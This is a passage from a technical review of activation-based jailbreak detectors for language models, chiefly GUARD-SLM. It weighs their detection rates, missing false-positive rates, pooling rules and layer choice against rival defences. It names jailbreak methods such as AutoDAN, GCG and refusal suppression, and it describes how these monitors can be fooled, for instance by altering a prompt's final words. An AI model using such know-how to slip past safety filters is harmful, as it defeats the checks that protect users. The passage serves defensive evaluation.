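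The reported figures are almost certainly detection rates, measured on malicious prompts alone. With one exception, every result on direct prompts is a multiple of 0.5%, which is what a test on 200 prompts would produce. Mia and colleagues also selected 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions. If they had included these, for a total of 400, about half the results should have ended in .25 or .75, and none does. The exception, 52.52% for Mistral at layer 0, is impossible with 200 prompts and is probably a misprint for 52.5%.

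A perfect score on 200 prompts is also an imprecise estimate of accuracy. A classifier that misses 1.5% of attacks in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 200. This calculation assumes independent prompts, but jailbreaks built from one template are far from independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Does the classifier recognise the harm or the wrapping?

At layer 0, the classifiers flagged every GCG prompt but only about half of the direct prompts. GCG leaves the harmful request in plain words, so the gibberish suffix it adds is the most likely reason for the extra detections.

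Cipher attacks lead to the same conclusion. A 7-billion-parameter model has almost certainly not decoded an encrypted request after a single layer. A classifier that flags the prompt at that point is probably responding to the encoding or the instructions around it, and would also flag a harmless request presented the same way.

The classifiers caught about half of plain requests at layer 0, but without the false-positive rate, it is impossible to tell how informative that layer is about such requests. A 50% detection rate would be no better than chance if the classifiers also flagged about half of benign prompts, but if they flagged only 2%, a harmful request would be 25 times as likely to be blocked as a harmless one.

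The low rate might also reflect unfamiliar phrasing. The direct malicious prompts in the training set came mainly from AdvBench and JailBreakV-28K, while the test prompts came from HarmBench. Early activations depend heavily on the exact words in a prompt, so a classifier might learn AdvBench's vocabulary and miss requests worded differently. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that their first-layer classifiers scored 94–98% on prompts from the datasets used in training, but caught only 23–33% of AdvBench prompts when AdvBench was left out of training. GUARD-SLM's layer-0 classifiers may therefore do much better on direct requests from AdvBench than on those from HarmBench.

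This changes the explanation for the 50% but does little to support the 100% as a measure of harm detection. The early classifiers flag requests from the same collection almost perfectly once a jailbreak surrounds them, whether they lack information about harm or just learned the wrong vocabulary.

At later layers, detection of direct prompts on Llama-2 rises from 53.0% to 99.5%, even though the requests come from a collection that was not a main source of the training data. These prompts have no jailbreak wrapping, so the model's processing must make something about the requests themselves easier to detect. That could be harm, or a topic or turn of phrase that harmful datasets share. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested the second possibility with a classifier that only counts words and short word sequences. It was more than 95% accurate on most of their datasets, close to the 98% or more that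 they got from activations. Mia and colleagues do not report a word-counting baseline, though it would have taken almost no compute.

Results from later layers also do not show how the classifier recognises jailbreaks. Detection rates for eight attacks were already at or near 100% at layer 0, which left little or no room for improvement at later layers, where more information about the request is available. The classifier at layer 16 might flag an AutoDAN prompt because of its harmful request, its elaborate template, or both. As with the t-SNE plots, testing harmless requests in the same templates would help distinguish these explanations.

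### Why is Jailbroken harder to detect?

Jailbroken is the only attack on which detection clearly depends on the layer. It includes both heavy transformations, such as encoding, and light ones, such as asking the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Lightly altered prompts look much like direct prompts, and the early-layer classifiers often miss direct prompts.

A rough calculation shows that the mix of heavily and lightly altered prompts could explain the results at layer 0. Suppose the classifiers catch every heavily altered prompt, and catch lightly altered prompts at the same rate as direct ones. On Llama-2, they miss 47% of direct prompts and 13.6% of Jailbroken prompts, so about 29% of the Jailbroken set would have to be lightly altered. The same calculation gives about 25% for Vicuna and 28% for Mistral. These estimates are fairly close, as expected if the mix of prompts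 causes the misses.

But the explanation fails in the later layers. Between layers 13 and 31, detection on Llama-2 rises from 96.5% to 99.5% for direct prompts but falls from 99.26% to 98.47% for Jailbroken. On Mistral, detection for Jailbroken falls further, from 98.72% to 93.38%. Some transformed prompts apparently become harder to distinguish from benign ones in layers closer to the output. The published figures combine all the transformations, so they don't show which ones are affected.

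### Is recognising the wrapping good enough?

A filter that recognises only how a harmful request is disguised could still be useful. If the model reliably refuses harmful requests in plain words, the filter only needs to catch disguised ones.

This division of labour would not work for the many small models that comply with plainly worded harmful requests. They need a filter that catches those requests too, but GUARD-SLM's results are least consistent on plain requests.

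A classifier that recognises jailbreaks by their format may miss new formats and flag harmless prompts that are formatted unusually. Programmers paste in encoded text, novelists ask for scenes within scenes, and teachers give several worked examples before a question. These prompts resemble jailbreaks in form and are unlikely to appear often among the everyday instructions that make up the benign training data.

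### New prompts from familiar attacks

Mia and colleagues say their HarmBench results show strong robustness against unseen jailbreak prompts. The prompts may be new, but all nine attack methods also appear in the training set.

The test is very easy for an attack with a fixed template, such as DeepInception, because each test prompt differs from hundreds of training prompts by only a sentence or so. A classifier that measures similarity to stored examples should recognise it easily. PAIR and TAP are harder tests because a language model writes each prompt afresh, though that model's instructions still push its prompts towards a few common strategies. The near-perfect scores on these two attacks are therefore somewhat more impressive than the score on DeepInception.

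A stricter test would train the classifier on eight attacks and measure detection on the ninth. The published tables do not include such a test. Repeating it for each of the nine attacks, across three models and 32 layers, would mean training 864 classifiers, but the stored activations could be reused, so the language models would not need to be run again. In their conclusion, Mia and colleagues list more complex, unseen and adaptive attacks as future work, which reflects what they have tested so far more fairly than the claim about robustness does.

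### Could cutting long prompts make them easy to detect?

The 512-token limit could make the classifier's task easier for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. If the program cuts long prompts from the end, they lose the chat template's closing marker, so a classifier could separate them from short prompts by their last token alone.

If most of the long training prompts were jailbreaks, the classifier would learn that a missing marker means "malicious". Alpaca's instructions are mostly short, while AutoDAN templates and CodeChameleon prompts, which include code for decrypting the request, can run to hundreds of tokens. The classifier would then detect long jailbreaks almost perfectly at every layer, as Mia and colleagues found.

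But the classifiers also flagged at least 99.5% of GCG prompts at every layer. These prompts consist of a sentence-long request and a short suffix, so they fit within 512 tokens and would keep their closing marker. Truncation therefore cannot explain all the results, though it might have inflated them for the longest attacks.

The problem would not arise if the program cut text from the start of the prompt, or cut the user's text before adding the template. A short experiment could show whether the artefact occurs by adding 600 tokens of harmless text to the benign test prompts and checking whether the classifier starts to flag them. If it did, anyone who pasted in a long article and asked for a summary would get a refusal.

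A classifier could use prompt length to identify jailbreaks, even if no prompts were cut. Kawasaki and colleagues checked for this in their data, but the GUARD-SLM tables do not separate prompts by length.

### Comparison with other defences

Mia and colleagues also compared GUARD-SLM with seven other defences on Llama-2-7B, using HarmBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. With GUARD-SLM, the attack success rate (ASR) was zero for eight attacks and 0.74% for the ninth, Jailbroken. The averages below are simple means of the nine published rates, in per cent.

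| Defence | How it works | Average ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD-SLM | Classifies the last-token activation | 0.08 | 0.74 (Jailbroken) |
| In-context defence | Puts examples of refusals before the prompt | 0.94 | 5.00 (Cipher) |
| Goal prioritisation | Instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness | 1.05 | 3.79 (Jailbroken) |
| Self-reminder | Adds a reminder to answer responsibly | 4.40 | 25.50 (CodeChameleon) |
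| RA-LLM | Deletes random parts of the prompt and checks whether the model then refuses | 7.67 | 38.00 (CodeChameleon) |
| Self-evaluation | Asks the model to check an answer for harm | 8.06 | 28.00 (CodeChameleon) |
| Aligner | Has a second model correct the answer | 8.28 | 22.50 (CodeChameleon) |
| SmoothLLM | Runs several randomly altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote | 12.68 | 35.00 (TAP) |

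GUARD-SLM has the lowest average attack success rate (ASR), but two defences that only add text to the prompt come within about one percentage point of it. In-context defence reduced ASR to zero on six of the nine attacks, and goal prioritisation on four. Neither requires a training set of jailbreaks or access to activations.

Some of the zeros reflect little or no improvement, because undefended Llama-2 already had an ASR of 0% for GCG and 1% for ICA in the same study. The large reductions were on AutoDAN (from 100%), Cipher (from 78.25%), CodeChameleon (from 61%), TAP (from 58.5%) and DeepInception (from 46.5%).

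A different judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored these undefended rates, so small differences are hard to interpret. PAIR, for example, succeeded 18.0% of the time without a defence and 24.5% with SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM's random changes may have weakened the model's refusals, or the two judges may have used different thresholds for a successful attack. Mia and colleagues acknowledge that ASR can change with the judge, the generation settings and the random seed. The one-point gap between GUARD-SLM and in-context defence is small compared with this uncertainty, but the gap of nearly 13 points to SmoothLLM probably isn't.

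### The 0.74% is the miss rate

GUARD-SLM's only non-zero result is exactly the share of Jailbroken prompts that its layer-13 classifier misses on Llama-2 (100% − 99.26%). A filter of this kind affects ASR in a simple way:

ASR with the filter = miss rate × share of missed prompts that draw a harmful answer

The result would equal the miss rate only if every missed prompt drew a harmful answer. On Llama-2 without a defence, only 21.62% of Jailbroken prompts drew one. If the missed prompts drew harmful answers at that rate, the attack success rate (ASR) would be about 0.16%.

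It seems more likely that Mia and colleagues counted every miss as a successful jailbreak, without generating and judging the answers, than that the classifier missed only jailbreaks that work. That would be cautious, since it can only make GUARD-SLM look worse. But the comparison would then add nothing about GUARD-SLM beyond its detection rates, and the other seven defences would have faced a different test, in which a judge read the model's answers.

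The match also suggests that the comparison used Llama-2's layer 13, which has the highest detection rate on Jailbroken. Counting misses the same way at the final layer would give an ASR of 1.53%. The average over nine attacks would still be 0.17%, so choosing the best layer had little effect on GUARD-SLM's ranking.

GUARD-SLM gets a much larger advantage from its training data. Its classifier was trained on 9,830 examples of the nine attacks used in the test, while the other defences rely on instructions and reminders written without those examples. A text classifier trained on the same examples would have been a fairer comparison, and would have shown whether the activations add anything to what the text alone provides.

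### Would the ranking hold on other models?

Defences that instruct the model to be safe have an advantage on Llama-2. Such instructions can help only if the model already tends to refuse, and Llama-2 had the lowest attack success rate without a defence of the three models in the HarmBench tests (42.76%, compared with 69.10% for Vicuna and 68.58% for Mistral).

A separate study, *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), suggests how much this matters. It tested all seven rival defences on Vicuna-7B, using 50 HarmBench requests and Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge. The table compares AutoDAN's attack success rates (%) against these defences with those the GUARD-SLM study reported for Llama-2.

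| Defence | Llama-2-7B, Mia and colleagues | Vicuna-7B, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| In-context defence | 0.5 | 90.0 |
| Self-reminder | 1.5 | 84.0 |
| Goal prioritisation | 3.5 | 74.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 10.5 | 74.0 |
| RA-LLM | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| Aligner | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Self-evaluation | 1.0 | 0.0 |

In-context defence came closest to GUARD-SLM on Llama-2 but barely reduced AutoDAN's success on Vicuna. Self-evaluation, one of the weaker defences on Llama-2, stopped AutoDAN completely on Vicuna. The studies differ in their judges, their number of requests and probably their AutoDAN prompts, but a difference of 89 points is too large for the judges alone to explain. The result also depends on the attack, since in-context defence lowered Cipher's ASR on Vicuna from 33.8% to 2.3%.

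This comparison favours GUARD-SLM, whose classifier does not rely on the model to refuse. The classifier flagged every AutoDAN prompt on Vicuna, Mistral and Llama-2. Its advantage over added instructions may therefore be much larger on weakly trained models than on Llama-2.

However, Zhang and colleagues also tested Prompt Guard, a small classifier that uses only the prompt's text. It reduced the attack success rate to zero for AutoDAN and Cipher on Vicuna, so a filter can stop these attacks without using activations. Mia and colleagues' comparison does not include such a filter.

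### The missing false-positive rate

The main limitation Mia and colleagues acknowledge is that they designed and tested the defence mostly for small models. They argue that extracting activations from large models can take a lot of computation. That applies to collecting training data from every layer, but much less to a deployed filter, which needs one activation that the model computes anyway. They also warn about the variation in attack success rate. They do not list false positives as a limitation.

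The abstract describes GUARD-SLM as a method that filters out malicious prompts while preserving benign ones. The 200 Dolly prompts could have tested whether it preserves benign prompts, but the result tables give rates only for attacks. A filter that blocked every prompt would have a perfect detection rate and an ASR of zero. GUARD-SLM clearly doesn't block everything, since it let through about half of the direct harmful prompts at layer 0 and more than half of its training prompts were benign. But readers can't tell from the tables whether it blocks one innocent prompt in 1,000 or one in 20.

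Other researchers do publish false-positive rates. *TrajGuard*, which monitors activations while the model writes its answer, has an average defence rate of 95% over 12 attacks and a false-positive rate below 1.5%. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each defence caused refusals on XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Dolly prompts are a much easier test because they resemble the Alpaca instructions on which GUARD-SLM was trained. A low false-positive rate on Dolly would therefore not guarantee a low rate on harmless questions that contain alarming words.

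Two hundred benign prompts are also too few to show that false positives are rare. Even with no false positives among them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. Similar confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 benign prompts with no false positives. Mia and colleagues had 52,000 Alpaca prompts and could have set some aside for this test.

### Why one per cent can be too many

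Even a small false-positive rate matters because most prompts are innocent. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are jailbreaks, and its filter catches 99% of jailbreaks and wrongly blocks 1% of innocent prompts. The filter blocks 99 jailbreaks and 999 innocent prompts, so only about 9% of the prompts it blocks are jailbreaks.

The next table keeps the detection rate at 99% and changes only the false-positive rate.

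| False-positive rate | Jailbreaks blocked | Innocent prompts blocked | Share of blocked prompts that are jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 99 | about 1,499 | 6% |
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 10 | 91% |

In this example, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would stop one more jailbreak, while lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.5% would avoid wrongly flagging about 500 innocent prompts. GUARD-SLM's published results include precise detection rates but no false-positive rate.

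The proportion of refusals that are correct depends on the share of prompts that are attacks. If 10,000 of the 100,000 prompts were jailbreaks, the same filter would block 9,900 of them and 900 innocent prompts, so 92% of its refusals would be correct. A public chatbot that attracts attackers might come closer to this case than a writing assistant on someone's laptop. The harm from a wrongful refusal also varies. A user who gets an unexplained refusal may rephrase the question, but an automated program that depends on the model's answer may stop working. An operator would need to know the expected share of attacks and the false-positive rate on their own users' prompts to decide whether the filter is worth using.

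## Which tokens and layers carry the signal?

GUARD-SLM's classifier uses one token at one layer, while other detectors use many tokens, several layers or both. The choice of tokens often makes little difference when a classifier classifies a complete text once, but it matters far more when the classifier checks an answer while the model is still writing it. The best layers also differ between studies, probably because their classifiers separate different things.

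### Five pooling rules

A pooling rule turns the activations of a text's n tokens into one score. A linear probe gives each token t the score sₜ = w·hₜ + b, where hₜ is the token's activation at the chosen layer, w is a vector of learned weights and b is an offset. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared the first four rules below, which they took from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.

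| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | w·hₙ + b |
| Mean | w·(h₁ + … + hₙ)/n + b |
| Rolling (moving average, then maximum) | The largest value of (sᵢ + … + sᵢ₊ₖ₋₁)/k over all starting points i |
| Attention-weighted | Σ aₜ(v·hₜ) + b, where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ) |
| Added suffix token | w·hₙ₊₁ + b |

Because the probe is linear, the mean rule gives the same result whether it scores the average activation or averages the token scores. The rolling rule averages the scores in each run of k neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. It becomes the mean rule when k equals the length of the text, and takes the highest single token score when k is 1. Guan and colleagues used k = 16.

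The attention-weighted rule learns a second vector, q, which determines how much each token counts. The weights aₜ add up to 1, so one token's weight can rise only if the weight of others falls.

The designer can append a fixed suffix, either a token or a phrase, to the user's text and read the activation there. A chat template that closes the user's turn with a marker already adds such a suffix, so a last-token classifier that uses the template is in effect a suffix-token classifier. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related defence that applies linear probes to the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn. Guan and colleagues did not test an added suffix.

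### A ten-token example

In this example, the prompt is "Hi there! Please forge a passport for my friend", and each word and the exclamation mark counts as one token. The scores are invented, and a total above zero means "malicious".

| Token | Hi | there | ! | Please | forge | a | passport | for | my | friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | +4 | +2 | +3 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

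The scores add up to −5, so the mean is −0.5 and the prompt passes as benign. A rolling probe with a window of three tokens flags the prompt because "forge a passport" averages (4 + 2 + 3)/3 = +3. An attention-weighted probe could also flag it. If the three harmful tokens each had a weight of 0.25 and the other seven shared the remaining 0.25 equally, the score would be 2.25 − 0.5 = +1.75.

The last token scores −3, so the last-token rule misses the request too. The rule would usually do better on a real model, because attention can carry information about "forge a passport" forward to "friend", and the rule depends entirely on that transfer.

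Padding the text with 90 more harmless tokens at −2 each lowers the mean to −1.85, while the rolling score stays at +3. But a longer text gives a rolling probe more chances to raise a false alarm. If a harmless 16-token window has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless text with 62 separate windows (about 1,000 tokens) has a 6% chance of triggering at least one alarm. An operator therefore has to set the threshold using texts of realistic length.

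### The last token does poorly while an answer is unfolding

Guan and colleagues tested the four rules on answers by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is much larger than a small language model. Their probes read layer 48 of its 64 layers and were trained on 20,000 labelled prompt-response pairs. The model answered harmful requests under two jailbreaks: AIM, an instruction to play an amoral character, and refusal suppression, an instruction not to use the usual phrases for declining.

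In the first part of the experiment, each probe scored 829 complete interactions, of which 346 contained a harmful response. In the second, each probe rescored the text every 32 characters as the response unfolded, and the first score to cross a threshold counted as a detection. The table also includes two monitors that read only text: a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and the guard model Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B.

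| Monitor | AUROC, complete response | Streaming recall | Median point of first alarm | Safe responses with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29.1% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 25.7% | 14.5% |
| Rolling | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention-weighted | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15.4% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
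| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

On complete responses, the four probes score within 0.017 of each other. In streaming, the last-token probe misses more than a third of harmful responses and raises the most false alarms of the four. A different threshold could reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

The likely cause is that the last-token probe was trained on tokens at the end of complete responses, but in streaming it reads the most recent token, which is often in the middle of a sentence. Its score can then jump from one check to the next. A few high scores on safe responses force the threshold up, so the probe misses harmful responses that score below it.

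The mean probe's recall looks almost as good as the rolling probe's, differing by about two responses out of 346. But the rolling probe raises the alarm in half the time and wrongly flags about 3 of the 172 safe responses, compared with 14 for the mean probe. The exact rates are uncertain because these counts are small and the thresholds came from only 28 safe responses.

Small calibration sets also made thresholds unreliable on complete responses. Guan and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate using 51 safe responses. On the test set, the actual rate was 19.0% for the mean probe, 12.2% for the rolling probe and 10.4% for the last-token probe. The mean probe had the highest AUROC of the four, but its threshold would have blocked almost four times as many safe responses as intended.

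### Detecting a bad prompt and detecting a bad answer are different tasks

GUARD-SLM's classifier reads only the token position it was trained on, so the 61.8% is not evidence against it. The last-token probe's 0.972 on complete responses is the closer comparison, because there the probe also reads only the position it was trained on.

Even that figure is based on whether responses are harmful, rather than whether prompts are jailbreaks. All the responses in this experiment came from jailbreak prompts, including those counted as safe because the model refused or wrote nothing harmful. A filter that flagged every jailbreak prompt would therefore have a false-positive rate of 100% by this standard. A monitor that perfectly detected harmful responses would also ignore every failed attack, which GUARD-SLM labels as malicious.

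A smaller experiment shows that the prompt alone may be a poor predictor of whether the answer will be harmful. Guan and colleagues collected 1,250 runs of a Qwen3-4B model that reasons before answering. For 82 of the prompts, some runs ended in a safe answer and others in a harmful one. Text monitors given only the prompt predicted harmful answers at about chance level, with AUROCs of 0.495 and 0.513. A rolling probe on the reasoning reached 0.696, and the fine-tuned text monitor did about as well (0.672) when it was also given the reasoning.

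### The small-model results come from a large model's activations

Guan and colleagues also scored answers written by Qwen2.5-1.5B and the reasoning model Qwen3-4B, but they ran each finished interaction through Qwen2.5-32B and applied the probes to the larger model's activations. The results show whether a large model can monitor a small one, but not how well probes would work on the small model's own activations.

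| Probe | AUROC, 1.5B | Streaming recall, 1.5B | AUROC, 4B | Streaming recall, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.844 | 2.4% | 0.784 | 31.1% |
| Last token | 0.917 | 33.8% | 0.783 | 9.6% |
| Rolling | 0.962 | 76.9% | 0.887 | 58.7% |
| Attention-weighted | 0.935 | 70.1% | 0.722 | 31.1% |

The rolling probe is again the best of the four, now by a wide margin. The mean probe's streaming recall falls from 90.8% on the large model's own answers to 2.4% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model's, though its AUROC on complete responses is still 0.844. Most of this drop probably comes from the threshold, since the small model's texts may score lower overall, whether harmful or not. For the 4B model, the probes also had to process its reasoning, where it can discuss a harmful request at length before declining it.

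Someone who runs a small model on a laptop would gain little from this arrangement, because it also requires a 32-billion-parameter model. The experiment supports using the rolling rule to monitor answers, but a developer would still need to train and test it on the small model's own activations.

### Does averaging destroy the signal?

The evidence conflicts on whether averaging activations across a prompt's tokens works well. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues found that this averaging, called mean pooling, was only 33.2% accurate on SneakyPrompt, a set of disguised requests for sexual images. Using the last token instead was about 60 percentage points more accurate. They conclude that averaging dilutes a signal concentrated near the end of the prompt.

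Dilution alone does not explain a score that low, because a classifier with no signal would be right about half the time. This one was wrong twice as often as it was right. The averaged activations apparently differed between the two classes, but in the opposite direction from the training data, which suggests that the training and test prompts were poorly matched. Averaging can work when they match, as it did in Kawasaki and colleagues' broadest test.

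The same study shows that the last token's activation depends strongly on nearby text. Liu and colleagues added disclaimers, such as a statement that the content is fictional, before or after a harmful prompt and measured how far the activation moved. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average cosine distance from the original (0 means the same direction) was 0.09 with the disclaimer before the prompt and 0.47 with it after. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were almost identical. An attacker who can choose the prompt's final words can therefore considerably change the input to a last-token classifier, at least if no fixed marker follows those words.

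### Combining several layers

SIREN, the detector that Jiao and colleagues built, averages over tokens but keeps information from every layer. It works in four steps:

1. Average the activations over all tokens, separately at each layer.
2. Train a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. Keep the numbers with the largest weights, which Jiao and colleagues call safety neurons.
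3. Multiply each layer's selected numbers by α = (f − f_min)/(f_max − f_min), where f is the F1 score of that layer's probe on validation data. The worst layer gets a weight of 0 and the best gets 1.
4. Join the results into one vector and train a small neural network on it.

On Llama-3.2-1B, the detector reached an average F1 of 84.0% using only 571 of about 32,700 activation values, compared with 85.7% using all of them.

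Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on seven datasets of prompts and responses and tested it on four small models. Its average F1 was 85.6% on Qwen3-0.6B, 85.7% on Llama-3.2-1B, 86.7% on Qwen3-4B and 86.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. F1 varied little with model size, which is encouraging for very small models. Guard models built from the same four models averaged between 70.7% and 83.4%, but SIREN had the advantage of training on examples from the same seven datasets.

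On Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probe reached about 79%, roughly 8 points less than SIREN. Some of SIREN's advantage may come from its neural network rather than the extra layers, since the single-layer probes were linear. Weighting the layers by α instead of equally added 1.3 points on each of the two smallest models.

SIREN can also score individual tokens. Jiao and colleagues remove the averaging step and run the same network on each token's activations to map which words look harmful. They illustrate the map with examples and word clouds but do not measure its accuracy. It is a plausible guide, but the network learned from averages over whole texts, and a single token's activations may look quite different. To monitor an answer as it is generated, they average over all the tokens so far. In that setting, SIREN did better on Qwen3-0.6B than on Qwen3-4B, and they do not explain why.

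Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach in Sentinel, which uses only the last token but reads it at several layers. They trained a small neural network on each layer, then discarded layers that responded to altered prompts much like one already chosen. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this left layers 1, 3, 6, 10, 12, 19 and 21. A final classifier takes the activations from all the chosen layers as input. Replacing one chosen set with a similar group of layers lowered accuracy only from 93.2% to 90.3%, so the exact choice doesn't seem critical.

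Liu and colleagues studied seven models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their tables report accuracy for the six models with up to 8 billion parameters, where it averaged 90.5% to 93.7% over four benchmarks. For the 72-billion-parameter model, they state an accuracy above 90% but tabulate only the computational overhead.

The averages don't show how poorly Sentinel did on Labelled, a mix of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic texts. Sentinel was about 84% accurate on every model, but about 84% of the texts are harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would do equally well. Sentinel's published precision and recall on Qwen3-4B imply that it did almost that, flagging practically every neutral text. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, Sentinel caught between 5% and 26% of the harmful texts, depending on the model.

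The training data probably explain this. The harmful examples were 1,000 descriptions of explicit images, and the benign ones were 1,000 short sentences about the warmth of home life. A classifier could separate these by treating anything unlike a cosy home scene as harmful, and it would then flag most jailbreaks too. Liu and colleagues' probes flagged 91.1% of prompts in a prompt-injection collection. That result is therefore weak evidence that the probes detect harm.

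### Reading uncertainty instead of activations

*What Intermediate Layers Know* uses every token without training a classifier. At a chosen layer, the method converts each token's activation into probabilities for the next token, skipping the remaining layers. It then calculates the entropy of those probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on a few. This gives each prompt a sequence of entropies, one per token.

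The score depends on the direction of that sequence. If the entropies were 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, three of the four steps would go down, so the monotonicity would be 0.75. Kendall's τ compares all ten pairs. Nine go down and one goes up, so τ = (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. For harmful prompts, entropy tended to fall on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B but rose on Gemma-7B.

At layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, monotonicity had a mean AUROC of 0.941 over six pairings of harmful and benign datasets. The mean was also 0.941 for Qwen3-8B, but only 0.759 for Gemma-7B. The method needs some labelled data to determine which direction indicates harm in each model. The harmful prompts were plain requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, so these figures don't measure how well the method detects requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts.

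When the benign prompts came from JailbreakBench, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones, the mean AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0.348. An AUROC below 0.5 means that harmless prompts usually got more suspicious scores than harmful ones. The paper attributes the drop to prompt structure and concludes that the signal reflects structure rather than harm.

### Following the answer as the model writes it

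*TrajGuard* tracks the model's activations during generation, on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. It first uses 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions to estimate two regions, one for each class, at eight layers. As the model writes, TrajGuard computes

r = d(benign) − d(malicious)

for each new token at each layer, where d is the distance to the centre of a region, adjusted for how widely that region spreads in each direction. A positive r means that the activation is closer to the malicious region.

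To reduce noise, TrajGuard averages r over the last eight tokens after dropping extreme values, then averages over the eight layers and blends the result with the previous score. If the score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and the model itself checks whether the prompt and partial answer are harmful. The answer ends if the result is "unsafe"; otherwise the score resets, so that an old false alarm doesn't immediately cause another.

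The finding behind this design seems to contradict GUARD-SLM. At the end of the prompt, the activations for jailbreaks often overlapped with those for benign instructions, and they moved towards the malicious region only as the answer developed. They took more than 37 tokens to cross the threshold on Llama-2-7B, but crossed it almost at once on Vicuna-7B. GUARD-SLM separated jailbreaks from benign prompts nearly perfectly at the end of the prompt, on the same two model families.

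The reference data probably explain the difference. TrajGuard's regions contain only plain instructions, so its score measures whether a prompt resembles a plainly worded harmful request. GUARD-SLM also trained on thousands of jailbreaks. A jailbreak could be far from plain harmful requests and still be easy to detect with a classifier trained on similar ones. Both results make sense if jailbreak prompts have a distinctive format that hides their resemblance to direct requests.

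### Early, middle or late layers?

Mia and colleagues claim that jailbreaks are visible in every layer. Others locate the useful signal in a narrower range of layers, but they gave their classifiers different tasks.

| Study | What the classifier separates | Where it works well |
|---|---|---|
| Mia and colleagues | Jailbreaks and plain harmful requests from everyday instructions | Every layer for most jailbreaks, middle and late layers for plain requests |
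| Zhou and colleagues | Malicious questions from normal ones | All but the first few layers |
| Liu and colleagues | Descriptions of explicit images from sentences about home life | From the first layer, more reliably in deeper ones |
| Jiao and colleagues | Harmful prompts and responses from safe ones | Middle layers |
| *What Intermediate Layers Know* | Plain harmful requests from ordinary ones, by entropy trend | About 50% to 85% of the way through |

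Classifiers can detect both wrapping and topic in early layers. GUARD-SLM's layer-0 results suggest this for wrapping, and topic can be detected early because explicit captions use different words from sentences about home life. The success of GUARD-SLM and Sentinel's probes at early layers is therefore compatible with the finding that middle layers are better at recognising harm.

Jiao and colleagues used datasets that come closer to testing for harm, because they cover many kinds of harmful content and include safe texts from the same sources. Vocabulary is a less reliable guide in these datasets, and classifiers perform better on the middle layers than on the early layers or the last one. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent meaning most fully, while the final layers turn it into a prediction of the next token.

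Jiao and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Liu and colleagues report a similar gap when harmful prompts are reworded, for instance as role play. The rewording cut refusals by 41% but lowered the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the activations of the reworded prompts diverged most sharply from those of the originals after layer 25 of 28. One would expect this if the last layers mainly prepare the answer's opening words, which differ between a refusal and a compliant reply.

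The signal can also exist in models that were not trained to refuse. The Llama and Gemma models in the entropy study were base models, as were some of the models Zhou and colleagues tested. A classifier trained on a chat model could still detect signs of an upcoming refusal, especially in late layers. If it did, it would be least useful when a jailbreak works, because those signs would be missing.

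Even with the same prompts and models, the best layer depends on the measurement. In the entropy study, trends across tokens were most informative in the middle layers, and average entropy at the final layer. Choosing the final layer lowered Kendall's τ from 0.796 to 0.458 on Gemma-7B, but only from 0.752 to 0.743 on Qwen3-8B.

A direct test would write harmful and harmless requests in both plain and jailbreak formats, then train separate probes at each layer to predict the format, the harm and whether the model refuses. If results on the best layer differ because the probes were trained to predict different things, the format probes should succeed in the earliest layers, the harm probes should peak in the middle, and the refusal probes should do best near the output. A developer could run this test on one 7-billion-parameter model and use the results to choose a layer for the kind of prompt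 that model fails to refuse.

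## Does detection hold on unfamiliar prompts and against informed attackers?

Detection usually falls when prompts come from outside the training data, sometimes so far that the classifier becomes useless. How far it falls depends on what is unfamiliar. A prompt can be new in four ways:

- The harmful topic is new. For example, a classifier trained on requests about weapons and drugs receives one about election fraud.
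- The attack method is new, so the request arrives in a wrapping that the training set lacked.
- The benign traffic is new, such as emails or code for a classifier trained on short everyday instructions.
- The attacker is adaptive, meaning that they know of the defence and tailor prompts to it.

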